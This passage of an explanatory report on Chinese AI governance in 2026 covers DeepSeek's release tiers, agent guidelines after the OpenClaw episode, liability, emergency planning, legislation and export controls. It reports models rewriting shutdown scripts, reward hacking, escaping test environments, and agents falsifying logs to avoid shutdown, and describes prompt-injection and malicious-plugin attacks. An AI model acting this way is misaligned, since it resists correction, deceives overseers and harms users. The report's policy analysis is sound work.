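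M4's results mean that Chinese models can do more than V4 Pro can. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro, DeepSeek's model, could not complete an attack on a live target, but a few weeks later MiniMax reported that M4 had attacked MiniMax itself. MiniMax had a reason to publicise these results, since they advertise the model as well as warn about it. Limiting the full version to Chinese institutions served technology security as much as safety, because foreign defenders whose software contains the same flaws will not be able to use it.

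### Staged releases and safety teams

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. A staged release gives the developer of an open-weight model time to fix dangerous flaws before copies spread. The developer can first offer the model to a few testers, or only through its own servers. How much this improves safety depends on what the developer looks for during the delay and whether it would stop the next stage if it found a serious problem.

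Z.ai was already more open than most of its Chinese competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) noted that Z.ai had shared more about how it assesses risks. However, reviewers thought that companies in general still neglected important dangers and that outside reviews were far from independent.

ByteDance set up a new safety department in autumn 2026. Its cloud business had promised a specialist safety team when it signed the AI Safety Commitments in 2024, so the department is a sign that the company is assigning more people to that work. The department's value depends on whether it can delay a launch, which outsiders usually learn only when it and the product team disagree in public.

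Other companies disclose little. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire when the institute graded nine developers in July 2026. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral didn't answer either. The reviewers found that every company was weakest at preventing existential risks.

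### DeepSeek opens up

By September 2025, DeepSeek had reportedly tested its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, could not establish when the tests took place or what they covered. By autumn 2026, the company was explaining how it discourages reward hacking in agents, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Concordia AI saw this behavior in DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which looked up answers and exploited flaws in the test environment. In November, DeepSeek let Concordia AI publish the company's unflattering shutdown figures and, a week later, released a 12-page summary of its own risk policy.

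DeepSeek's policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The company decides separately whether to offer a model on its servers and whether to publish the weights. Before it publishes any weights, it tests the model on all four risks with the guardrails off, since people will download that version. It then compares the model with the strongest open model and leading closed ones.

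| Tier | The model's dangerous abilities | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Normal safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | As a rule, no release, unless the analysis shows a safety margin below the red line; the committee must also approve |

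DeepSeek assigns a separate tier to each risk. To use invented figures, if the strongest open model solved 60 of 100 hacking tasks and the best closed model solved 85, a new DeepSeek model that solved 70 would be L2 for cyberattacks. The committee would then have to approve the release, even if the model were L1 for everything else. In practice, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed limits. If the remaining risk is too high, the company can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to ifeng's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

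The argument for measuring a model against its competitors is that attackers gain little from a model weaker than one they can already download. But the permitted level of danger then rises whenever any company publishes a more dangerous model. If a careless competitor released a model that could design a pathogen, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker one as L1 without a red-line analysis. Moonshot's promise not to extend the frontier has the same flaw. An absolute threshold, like the red lines in the Shanghai framework, does not change when other developers release more dangerous models.

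The tiers also depend much more on what a model can do than on what it tends to do. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open model in every area. Under the new policy, it would presumably have been L1 in every area, despite the rewritten shutdown scripts. DeepSeek tests how models tend to behave, so the normal assessment might have caught the problem, but the tiers don't require extra scrutiny for it.

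DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members. They come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the company brings in outside experts when it thinks they are needed, according to Liu's (2026) article *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* on the Chinese financial news site Yicai. DeepSeek separates the people who evaluate models from those who release them, but some of the committee's members have a direct interest in a launch. Liu reasonably doubts that companies will always keep such promises when they conflict with profit. DeepSeek will state in future model cards which risks it assessed and why it published the weights, but it has not promised to publish the full analysis behind an L3 release, the decision outsiders would most want to check.

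## How does China prepare for AI agents that exceed their instructions?

DeepSeek's V4 Pro rewrote its shutdown script in a test, where it could do no damage. Months earlier, many Chinese companies had given agents access to real mailboxes and databases. The government responded in 2026 by warning about one such agent, OpenClaw, and then issuing guidelines for agents in general. In September, the Supreme People's Court explained who is liable when AI causes harm.

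### The OpenClaw episode

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computer or a rented cloud server. It works continuously, makes its own decisions, and uses whatever files, programs and online services it can reach. If a user asked it to tidy an inbox, it would read the messages and decide which to delete. If it misunderstood the request, it could empty the mailbox, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer.

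OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Anyone could install and adapt it without a supplier's permission. National policy probably helped too. In August 2025, the State Council had set a target of more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 for AI agents, new smart devices and similar applications, so a local office that tried OpenClaw could reasonably think it was doing what Beijing wanted. Central regulators then restricted OpenClaw at government agencies and state-owned companies, citing data security.

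The first official warning came on 5 February, when MIIT's database of software flaws reported "relatively high security risks" in some versions. In mid-March, the national computer emergency team (CNCERT) warned of four dangers, which AI Safety in China summarises:

- Prompt injection: an attacker hides instructions in a web page. The agent reads the page during a task, mistakes the hidden text for a command and leaks the user's data.
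- Misunderstanding: the agent misreads what the user wants. CNCERT warned that it might completely delete emails or important production data.
- Malicious plugins: an add-on that seems useful contains harmful code.
- Known flaws: attackers exploit weaknesses in the software that are already public.

Misunderstanding is the only one of these risks that can occur without an attacker, so security patches do little to prevent it. Plugins are also hard to check. In the SkillJect experiment, researchers hid malicious code in the helper scripts of plugins for coding agents and wrote innocent-looking instructions that triggered it. The attack worked 95 percent of the time across four models, compared with 11 percent for a cruder version, AI Safety in China reports.

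A week after CNCERT's warning, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" ("lobster farming" is users' nickname for running OpenClaw). The manual also warned that the agent could spread misinformation. Its title drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu.

The authorities followed their warnings with instructions. CNCERT wrote separate advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. TC260 drafted a guide to installing, configuring, using and uninstalling OpenClaw, and to choosing a cloud service for it. The industry alliance AIIA, which had organised safety commitments on agents in February, told organisations to monitor agents in real time and shut down anything risky as soon as they found it. AIIA's tests of cloud providers are a sensible start because a few providers can change the default settings for many users,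 but the tests do less for people who run the agent on their own computers.

### The May 2026 guidelines

In May, the CAC, the state planning body (NDRC) and MIIT issued implementation opinions on agents, a policy document that guides the work of ministries and industry. An official told reporters that they issued the opinions because agents have a lot of autonomy and extensive permissions, which can lead to privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2026).

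The three agencies want developers to get better at detecting improper behaviour by agents, intervening in it, blocking it and recovering from it. With an agent that tidies mailboxes, this could work as follows:

1. Detect: a monitor notices that the agent has deleted 400 messages in a minute.
2. Intervene: the monitor pauses the agent and asks the user whether this was intended.
3. Block: if the user says no, the system withdraws the agent's access to the mailbox.
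4. Recover: the system restores the messages from a backup.

The Chinese text of the guidelines is weaker than the account in The Straits Times, which reported that they "require" developers to improve these abilities. In the bilingual version published by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, the four steps appear in a passage on developing better software tools for agents. The passage sets no deadline, pass mark or penalty.

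Users should also keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions, according to The Straits Times. This is hard in practice because an agent may take hundreds of small steps in an hour, and a user who has to approve each one will soon approve them without looking. A more practical rule would require the agent to ask before any step that is hard to undo, such as a payment or a permanent deletion.

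In the same document, the agencies promote wider use of agents. They call for better models and training data, longer memory for agents, and a common protocol that lets agents from different companies work together. They list 19 priority uses, in fields including energy, healthcare, the courts and banking, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026). Mistakes in these fields can cause serious harm. The agencies want to start with easy uses before moving on to difficult ones, but the 70 percent target leaves little time for that.

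| Subject | What the agencies did | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour | Set it as an aim for developing tools | No |
| The user's final decision | Set it as a principle | Not by itself |
| Standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security | Supported the drafting of mandatory standards | Only once such a standard takes effect |
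| Data protection, cybersecurity and public AI services | Built on the existing rules | Yes, under those rules |

### Can developers detect and stop a misbehaving agent?

Chinese research suggests that the four steps are feasible for ordinary failures. AIR, a system from Tianjin University, monitors an agent while it works, guides it through containing and repairing any damage, and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. According to AI Safety in China, it succeeded more than 90 percent of the time at each stage in tests on agents that write code, use computers or control machines.

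Detection is the weak point when an agent hides what it is doing. Researchers at Fudan University found that weaker agents cause harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguise improper actions as legitimate work. A study from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile tested ten frontier models in situations where only a malicious act could complete the task. Eight misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time, though results from such situations are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in everyday use. Some agents that faced shutdown falsified logs and hid errors, which shows that a monitor shouldn't rely on records the agent can edit.

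TC260 addressed some of these problems in a 90-page report on agents in the spring. It identified 11 threats and proposed limits on what an agent may do by itself, along with ways for the system to intervene. Most of the report and much of Framework 3.0's appendix on agents concern near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools.

### Who pays when software causes harm?

On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court published a 24-article opinion on AI disputes, its first such document, according to the court's announcement (2026). The lawyer Sarah Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the opinion creates no new law but has considerable authority over how courts apply existing laws.

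Liability for harm caused by AI is generally based on fault. The AI itself can't be liable, and the injured person must usually prove that the developer, provider or user acted carelessly. Strict liability, under which carelessness doesn't matter, applies only where a law provides for it. To judge fault, courts should consider how autonomous, transparent and risky the system is, what the parties did to prevent harm, and how well they could foresee and control the danger.

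The Hangzhou hallucination case shows how a provider can win under this approach. In June 2025, a user named Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated the claim and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It later acknowledged the mistake and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court held that an AI has no legal personality, so its promise did not bind the company.

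According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), the court rejected strict product liability because generative AI has no specific purpose to test against a quality standard and its output doesn't normally pose a high risk. The second reason is less convincing for agents, because a false sentence about a campus is easy to check, but an agent with access to a company's files can do damage before anyone reads its output.

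Suppose Grey Willow, the fictional start-up from earlier sections, sells an office agent. A design studio asks it to clear out old emails, and it deletes the only copies of several contracts, which costs the studio 80,000 yuan. The outcome would probably depend on the safeguards:

- If the agent normally asks before deleting anything and keeps deleted mail for 30 days, but the studio switched off both features, Grey Willow would have a good defence.
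- If the agent deletes mail immediately, with no warning or backup, the studio would have a strong case. CNCERT publicly warned of this kind of failure in March, so Grey Willow could hardly call it unforeseeable.

The May guidelines don't bind companies, but a judge might treat the recommended safeguards as a measure of what a careful developer would do.

Sarah Zhao reports that the Supreme People's Court chose the fault rule partly to avoid discouraging innovation while the industry is young. Wu's *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* defends the rule on principle, arguing that calling an activity "high-risk" is not enough to justify strict liability. A fault rule also lets judges look closely at what each party did, but it disadvantages victims who can't see inside the system and therefore can't prove what went wrong. The court's adjudication committee was aware of the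 need to protect users, and one view at its meeting was that judges should curb developers' appetite for profit and make them take more responsibility for safety, according to *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026) in the court's newspaper, 人民法院报.

### Who pays when a machine causes harm?

Cars and robots are physical products, so product liability applies to them. An injured person must show that a defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

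The court's rules are most detailed for cars. Suppose a driver switches on driver assistance on a motorway and looks at a phone. The software fails to recognise a parked truck and hands back control one second before the crash, which injures a road worker.

1. The driver is at fault. In a criminal case that the Supreme People's Court published as guidance in February, it held that a person who switches on driver assistance is still the driver.
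2. The worker can also claim against the manufacturer or seller. If a defect and the driver's mistake together caused the injury, courts should support a claim against both.
3. The court can order the manufacturer to hand over complete records from the driver-assistance system. These could show whether it detected the truck and when it gave up control.

Manufacturers can no longer escape liability just because the system switched off before impact, as the business news site 每经网 explains in *“临危甩锅”成历史！* (2026). But the road worker still has to prove a defect. Chambers describes a case in which a court found no defect because the manufacturer had clearly told users about the system's technical limits. If Chinese courts apply that reasoning here, a warning in the manual could defeat the worker's claim, even though the worker never had a chance to read it. The manufacturer's advertising could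 help the worker, because courts also consider what it led consumers to expect.

A draft revision of the road traffic law, which legislators first reviewed in August 2026, would make the manufacturer or importer of a fully self-driving car responsible for traffic violations that occur in automated mode. Cars with only driver assistance would remain under the ordinary rules.

Robots have received less attention. In June, Wang Jiangqiao, a judicial official in Hangzhou, outlined "layered liability" for robots that cause harm (Li, 2026, *Chinese judge addresses legal questions as embodied AI industry booms*). His outline came three months before the Supreme People's Court's opinion and doesn't bind other courts. Product liability would most likely cover harm caused by a warehouse robot with a faulty sensor. Liability is harder to assign when a robot works properly but injures someone because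 a separate software agent gave it a bad command. The robot's manufacturer could argue that its product had no defect, and the agent's provider could argue that the fault rule applies.

### Planning for an AI emergency

Liability rules decide who pays after an accident. China has also begun to include AI in its large system for managing emergencies as they happen. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security as an area for monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, this means the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. But the list also includes network data security, where most incidents are far from catastrophic, so AI's inclusion alone does not establish this.

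China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. TC260 used the same phases in its September 2025 guide for AI emergencies. The guide covers harmful content, data incidents such as leaks and poisoning, and attacks on AI systems, according to AI Safety in China. TC260 grades an incident by the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. In the response phase, a company may have to suspend the service or retrain the model. Afterwards, it should review what went wrong and update its plans.

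These procedures would help if an agent began deleting data at hundreds of companies. They are less suited to an agent that copies itself to outside servers, since suspending the original service would not stop the copies.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* proposes filling part of this gap with rules for developers. A frontier safety policy is a developer's commitment to take specific precautions if a model reaches a specific level of dangerous ability. For example, a company might promise to keep a model off the internet if it can copy itself to a new server without help. Such policies would fit the first two phases, because the company prepares its precautions in advance and its tests give early warning.

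The paper recommends that, to register, a company should have to adopt a policy with several thresholds above its current model's abilities and pass tests for catastrophic risks. The company could use the Shanghai AI Laboratory's existing tests. In a February 2024 draft of its safety requirements, TC260 had already told developers to pay attention to models that could copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons.

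Registration is a practical place to add these tests because companies already have to register. But it doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, so the proposal would also need to apply during development. The paper also acknowledges that safety policies work only for dangers that developers can anticipate and measure, and that companies may under-report problems when they audit themselves. To show how fragile voluntary promises can be, it cites Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

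### Near misses

China has no public requirement to report near misses, such as an agent that escapes its test environment but is caught before it does damage. TC260's guide calls for companies to notify regulators of significant incidents, but it grades incidents mainly by the harm they cause, so a near miss could rank very low or not count at all.

The public therefore learns about near misses largely by chance. MiniMax chose to disclose that its M4 model had escaped a test environment and attacked the company's own systems. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a test environment in August while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it.

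The fault rule gives companies a reason not to report problems with their agents. If Grey Willow reported that its agent had almost deleted a customer's files, the next customer to lose files could use the report to show that the company knew of the danger. Regulators could reduce this problem by keeping some reports confidential or by stating that a report is not an admission of fault. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already includes the second protection for serious incidents.

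## Is a general AI law or a full set of safety standards coming?

Companies in China may eventually have to disclose more about near misses. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning body (NDRC), said the government would push AI developers and operators to disclose risks promptly and to report safety incidents and security flaws. Wang also promised to speed up work on a general AI law and on safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. TC260 is already drafting some of the standards. A general law is unlikely before the second half of 2027 because the government hasn't yet sent a bill to the legislature.

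### What the government announced in November

Wang, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, was speaking at a press conference on the Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030. 每经网's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026) reports these promises about AI rules:

- "Foundational and comprehensive" legislation will form the main framework of China's AI law.
- Further laws will deal with data, computing power and algorithms, and with the most important uses of AI.
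- Safety standards and ethical guidelines will cover the full life cycle of AI systems.
- The government will review the rules regularly and change those that no longer fit.
- Departments will work towards recognising each other's regulatory findings, which could spare companies some duplicate checks.
- Regulators will set up sandboxes for different fields, with procedures for entering, testing and leaving.

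Wang gave no date for any of these, except that they belong to the work of the five-year period.

Some English-language coverage made the announcement sound more like a response to runaway AI. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a news summary that draws on a Bloomberg report, describes the planned protections as among the most comprehensive efforts against AI escaping human control. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba as companies likely to fall under the rules. In 每经网's account, however, Wang talked about job losses, algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes, privacy leaks and emotional dependence on AI, and did not mention loss of control. The same outlet reported that Wang had said in July that AI must stay under human control, so the concern is not new to the NDRC, although this announcement was about other risks.

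Little of the legislative programme was new either. In its 2026 plan, released on 11 May, the State Council had already promised to speed up "comprehensive" AI legislation and to improve the laws on data, computing power, algorithms and key uses. Ctrl+AI+Reg (2026), a newsletter on AI regulation, notes that the Party's Central Committee approved that plan, so the plan has support beyond a single ministry. On 31 July, NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi promised to speed up the legislative process for an "AI Law", according to the technology site IT之家. The promises about life-cycle standards and incident reports are more useful to watch, because the government could carry them out without a new law.

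### Where AI stands in the legislature's plans

The National People's Congress meets in full once a year, so its Standing Committee passes most laws. A government bill usually goes through these steps:

1. Ministries draft the bill, the Ministry of Justice reviews it, and the State Council approves it.
2. The State Council submits the bill to the Standing Committee, and a minister explains it there.
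3. The Standing Committee normally discusses the bill at three sessions, about two months apart at the least. It publishes drafts for comment and revises them along the way.
4. The committee votes, and the president signs the law.

China's AI law is still at the research and drafting stage. The State Council wants to "speed up" the work, but the Standing Committee's plan for 2026 is more cautious, according to quotations from both in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). The legislature asks the bodies concerned to proceed with research and drafting, and says it will schedule a review depending on circumstances. The law is therefore a preparatory item, with no review scheduled for 2026. The year's agenda was already long, with 15 bills to continue reviewing and 19 new ones to take up, according to GMT8 Press' *The 2026 legislative work plan* (2026).

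None of the ten bills on the August agenda was an AI law, according to a list in the People's Daily, but one of them does regulate AI. Justice Minister He Rong presented that bill, a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, on 25 August. Under the draft, a self-driving car must pass a test of whether it follows traffic rules before its owner can register it and use it on the road. Manufacturers also may not exaggerate what their cars can do, the newspaper reported. Chinese legislators can therefore regulate a dangerous use of AI without first agreeing on what a general AI law should contain.

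If the State Council submitted an AI bill early in 2027, the bill would finish its three readings in mid-2027 at the earliest. This assumes that the ministries finish soon and legislators raise few objections. Even early 2027 may be optimistic, because Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reported that He Rong was still promising faster *research* on AI legislation in March 2026.

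### Why the government chose narrower rules

Earlier government plans included a stand-alone AI law, according to Chambers. China Briefing, a business information service, reports that China took the law off its legislative agenda for 2025 and chose pilots, standards and targeted rules instead. Later that year, legislators added a clause on AI to the existing Cybersecurity Law. English-language reports sometimes confuse this amendment with a stand-alone law. For example, the subheading of Singh's article *China moves to boost AI oversight with focus on safety, data protection* calls it "China's proposed AI law".

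Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), defended the gradual approach in the Legal Daily interview. Zhi argues that AI raises such different problems in hospitals and banks that a law covering both could end up as a list of empty principles. Court cases and local laws can also show what works before the whole country has to follow it. In October, Outlook (瞭望), a state news magazine, made the same case for local AI laws, describing them as scouts for later safety regulation.

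Zhi would wait to write the general law until legislators understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how well the present rules work. These conditions are sensible, but there is no clear point at which they would be met. AI changed more in 2026 than in most earlier years, and legislators who wait to understand where it is going could wait a very long time.

A better argument for narrow rules is that they can be made faster. The Cyberspace Administration (CAC) brought its rules on AI companions into force less than seven months after publishing the draft. A bill's three readings alone might take about that long, and ministries would have to finish writing the bill first.

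### What the scholars' drafts propose

Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, reported on 4 November that China still had no national law specifically on AI. The "draft AI laws" that circulate in English are proposals by academics. They have no official status, and the legislature has not taken up any of them as a bill.

Two groups have been the most active in drafting a general AI law. One, at the CASS Institute of Law, wrote the AI Model Law and updates it often. The other, centered on the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), published the *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* in 2024. The AI policy database AGORA includes this draft with a warning that it has not been enacted. Scholars at Nanjing University have also written a proposal, and Caixin reported another from Zhejiang University in October 2026.

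The CASS and CUPL groups started with different approaches to controlling risky AI. CASS's first Model Law, in 2023, proposed a national AI office and a "negative list" of higher-risk AI that companies could develop or offer only with a permit. The CUPL draft places extra safety duties on "critical AI", a category that includes foundation models above a certain scale. A permit system lets officials stop a dangerous project before it begins, but they have to know in advance what belongs on the list. Extra duties are less burdensome for companies and leave more of the judgement to the developer.

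Both groups want lighter liability for people who give away open-source AI. This makes sense for a student who publishes a small tool, but it is harder to justify for the developer of a frontier model, because nobody can recall the model's weights once they are released.

Both groups paid more attention to frontier AI risks in early 2026, according to AI Safety in China. CASS outlined ten changes for version 4.0 of its Model Law. One would require developers to monitor and assess "extreme safety risks" from foundation models and to take technical measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control or a chain of failures. Another would extend these duties to agents. In an article that also names misuse and loss of control, the CUPL group called for legal rules on frontier safety standards, early warning, emergency response and accountability for extreme risks.

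According to the newsletter, extreme risks are now more likely to appear in a national law, if one comes. The groups seem to be converging, since CUPL has invited many of the Model Law's authors to contribute. But agreement among scholars who increasingly work together is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams. And Zhi, who works at the same institute as the CASS drafters, would rather wait for a general law.

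Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, of Tongji University, have a more specific proposal for open models. They don't think these models urgently need regulation yet, but warn that a jump in capability could change this quickly. China has no adequate way to assess an open model's risks, track where it spreads or look for backdoors in foreign ones, they argue. They propose a permanent risk assessment centre and three tiers:

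| Tier | Typical model |
|---|---|
| Limited risk from spread | Weak, or available to few people |
| Medium | Has civilian and harmful uses, but its distribution is controllable |
| High | Very capable, and a serious threat in the wrong hands |

The government could use the centre's findings under existing rules, even without a general law. But the middle tier looks weak unless the centre assesses a model before its developer publishes the weights.

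### Which standards are on the way

Standards are moving faster than the law. On 20 March 2026, TC260 announced WG9, a working group devoted to AI safety. Until then, a group that also handled quantum computing and other new technologies had done most of this work. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9. The vice-chairs are Wei Kai of CAICT and others from the national computer emergency team, a police research institute and a state centre that evaluates the security of information technology.

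In April TC260 named six priorities for the year:

- grading AI applications by risk
- assessing how mature a company's safety work is
- human-like services, such as AI companions
- agents
- guardrails
- data security and personal information

The group then met in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May. More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

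None of the six priorities specifically covers deception, dangerous knowledge or self-replication, though a standard on agents could include some of this. Zhou may push further. At WG9's first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's test results. WG9 could also start from the yellow and red lines that his laboratory helped to write. Turning a laboratory's red line into a national standard would still be difficult, because more than 200 organisations, including some that sell the models, would have opinions about where to draw it.

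WG9 is also supposed to propose a structured system of AI safety standards, which is the nearest thing to the "full set" that Wang promised. TC260's existing plan dates from version 1.0 of its safety framework, and in April AI Safety in China was expecting a new one. The new plan will be better evidence of the government's intentions than another promise to speed up.

Most of these standards will probably be recommended ones, but companies may find them as hard to ignore as the registration standard. China Briefing says sector-specific requirements, and possibly binding obligations, could build on the draft standard for grading applications.

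### One law or separate rules?

The best reason for a general law is that companies have to follow standards only where another rule requires it. Registration doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, so Grey Willow, the fictional start-up, could ignore even an excellent TC260 standard for such models. A law could require developers to test any model above some level of ability and report the results to a regulator before using it internally.

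A law could also set larger fines than a ministry can and decide which of the many agencies involved is in charge. Even Zhi wants legislators to move algorithm filing and safety assessment from ministry rules to a higher level of law within the next three to five years. State Security Minister Chen Yixin added to the pressure in September by calling for a comprehensive AI risk control system, China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported.

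Defenders of separate rules can answer that a law might lock in the wrong definitions. For example, a threshold based on the computing power used in training could miss a smaller model that later becomes dangerous through better tools. The CAC can correct such a mistake in its own rules in months. Companies also know the present rules, and a general law would create a period of uncertainty about how the old and new duties fit together.

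In the Legal Daily interview, Dai Xin of Peking University's law school suggests a compromise in which a framework law would set out which values and interests matter, who decides what, and by which procedure. Ministries and standards bodies could then fill in the details. Wang similarly talks of a main framework supplemented by laws on data, algorithms and particular uses.

This is probably the best design, provided the framework imposes actual duties. A general law could easily be as weak as the AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law, particularly since both official plans describe its purpose as the "healthy development" of AI. When a bill appears, the provisions to look for are a duty to test powerful models before internal use and a regulator with the power to stop a model.

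## Why does China publish its models and also restrict their export?

A general AI law is still some way off, but the Chinese government can already limit which AI technology leaves the country. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the Export catalogue, China's list of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Saillofest (2026) asked the same day whether this was the end of large open models from China, in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA*. But within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered with the Ministry of Commerce and completed open-source releases, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account of the state broadcaster.

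The Chinese government is much more worried about a foreign rival buying an AI company than about the company publishing its models. A company that publishes a model's weights gives everyone the same finished product but keeps its engineers, training data and most of its methods. A foreign rival that buys the company gets exclusive access to all of these.

### What the government wants to protect

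In the September article, State Security Minister Chen Yixin made the most alarming case for tighter control, calling American models a serious danger to China's critical information infrastructure, which includes the computer systems behind power, banking and transport. His fear is reasonable because AI agents have already broken into real systems, but Chinese export controls can't stop an American model. At most, they can keep Chinese attack tools away from people who might use them against China.

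The government also worries about chips. TC260's Framework 3.0 criticises foreign controls on the chip supply, and the October proposal suggests the same dependence on foreign supply. The Ministry of Commerce would give automatic licences to companies that send chip designs abroad for manufacture or build their own computing centres overseas, Xinhua (新华网) reported. The ministry wants to protect the designs but has to let some of them leave the country. It would have less reason to make these exports easy if Chinese factories could make enough advanced chips.

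The third worry is that Chinese AI companies will move abroad and sell themselves. Rong Zhihui's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the magazine South Reviews (南风窗), argues that one such case did a lot to bring about the new controls. Manus, an AI agent developed in China, attracted great attention in spring 2025:

1. That summer, the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore.
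2. In December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion and build the agent into its own products.
3. Less than two weeks after the deal became public, several Chinese ministries opened an investigation.
4. In April 2026, the state planning body's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it.
5. In August, Manus said it had ended the arrangement and was an independent company again.

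A research institute at Fudan University called this way of leaving China "bath-style" expansion, meaning that a company washes off its Chinese origin before a sale. South Reviews describes the Singapore company as a shell. That seems unfair, since Manus had moved its core staff to Singapore, but it explains why officials didn't accept that the company was now Singaporean.

Unwinding a purchase protects technology poorly, because engineers on both sides may already have shared what they know. The government has since tried to act earlier, through State Council rules on outbound investment that took effect on 1 July 2026. According to South Reviews, these rules mainly govern what companies do with their people and shares. The Export catalogue lists the technologies that are controlled. If another company followed Manus's route with a listed technology, the first controlled export could be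 the transfer to its own Singapore branch, long before any American buyer appeared.

### What is already in force

In Announcement No. 48, the government announced both a duty to register certain exports and a draft, and news reports often confuse the two. The duty took effect on 16 October and lasts until a revised catalogue comes into force, according to the official text from 商务部 (2026), the Ministry of Commerce. A company must register before it exports any of the 40 technologies in the annex, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The duty also covers exports that a company had begun but not finished by 16 October.

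The company must register if it:

- transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling the intellectual property
- licenses technology in China for use abroad
- comes under foreign ownership or control, when it owns such technology in China
- receives a notice from the ministry that some other kind of export needs registration

On the form, the company reports who is exporting the technology, who is receiving it and in which country, what the recipient will use it for, and roughly how much the deal is worth. The announcement sets no waiting period and gives no grounds for refusal, so formally the company is only giving notice. The ministry explained in published answers to reporters that the company must also decide for itself whether its technology is on the list. A company that gets this wrong could break the rule without knowing it.

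The draft catalogue would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and require licences for the other 26. The public could comment until 15 November. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed, and the announcement gives no date for a final version. The thresholds below come from the October draft, so an exporter would need to check for a final text before relying on them.

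The ministry calls the revision routine. It has adjusted the catalogue several times since 2001 and says it isn't targeting any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the proposal as part of China's competition with Washington. Both descriptions can be true, but a proposal covering 23 AI entries at once, six months after the Manus decision, is hard to explain as merely routine.

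### Which large models need a licence

Under the draft, the government would prohibit the export of models of any size trained on China's "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data". Core data is a legal category for information vital to national security, the economy or people's livelihoods. Important data is a broader category of sensitive information whose leak could cause serious public harm.

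The technology behind other large models would need a licence if the model meets any one of three tests, according to South Reviews:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations of computing in training.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its abilities rank among the ten best in the world.

Suppose Grey Willow, the fictional start-up from earlier sections, is now larger and has trained a model with 3 trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Like many large models, it is a "mixture of experts", which means it uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 60 billion.

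As a rule of thumb, engineers estimate the computing used in training by multiplying the number of active parameters by the number of tokens and then by six. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per active parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

6 × 60 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

This is about a ninth of the threshold. Grey Willow would have needed about 280 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10²⁶. The formula leaves out practice on tasks after the main training run, but that practice would have to use more than eight times as much computing as the main run to reach the threshold. The model still needs a licence because its 3 trillion parameters exceed the limit of 2 trillion.

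The next table compares this model with two alternatives, also invented. All three train on 30 trillion tokens.

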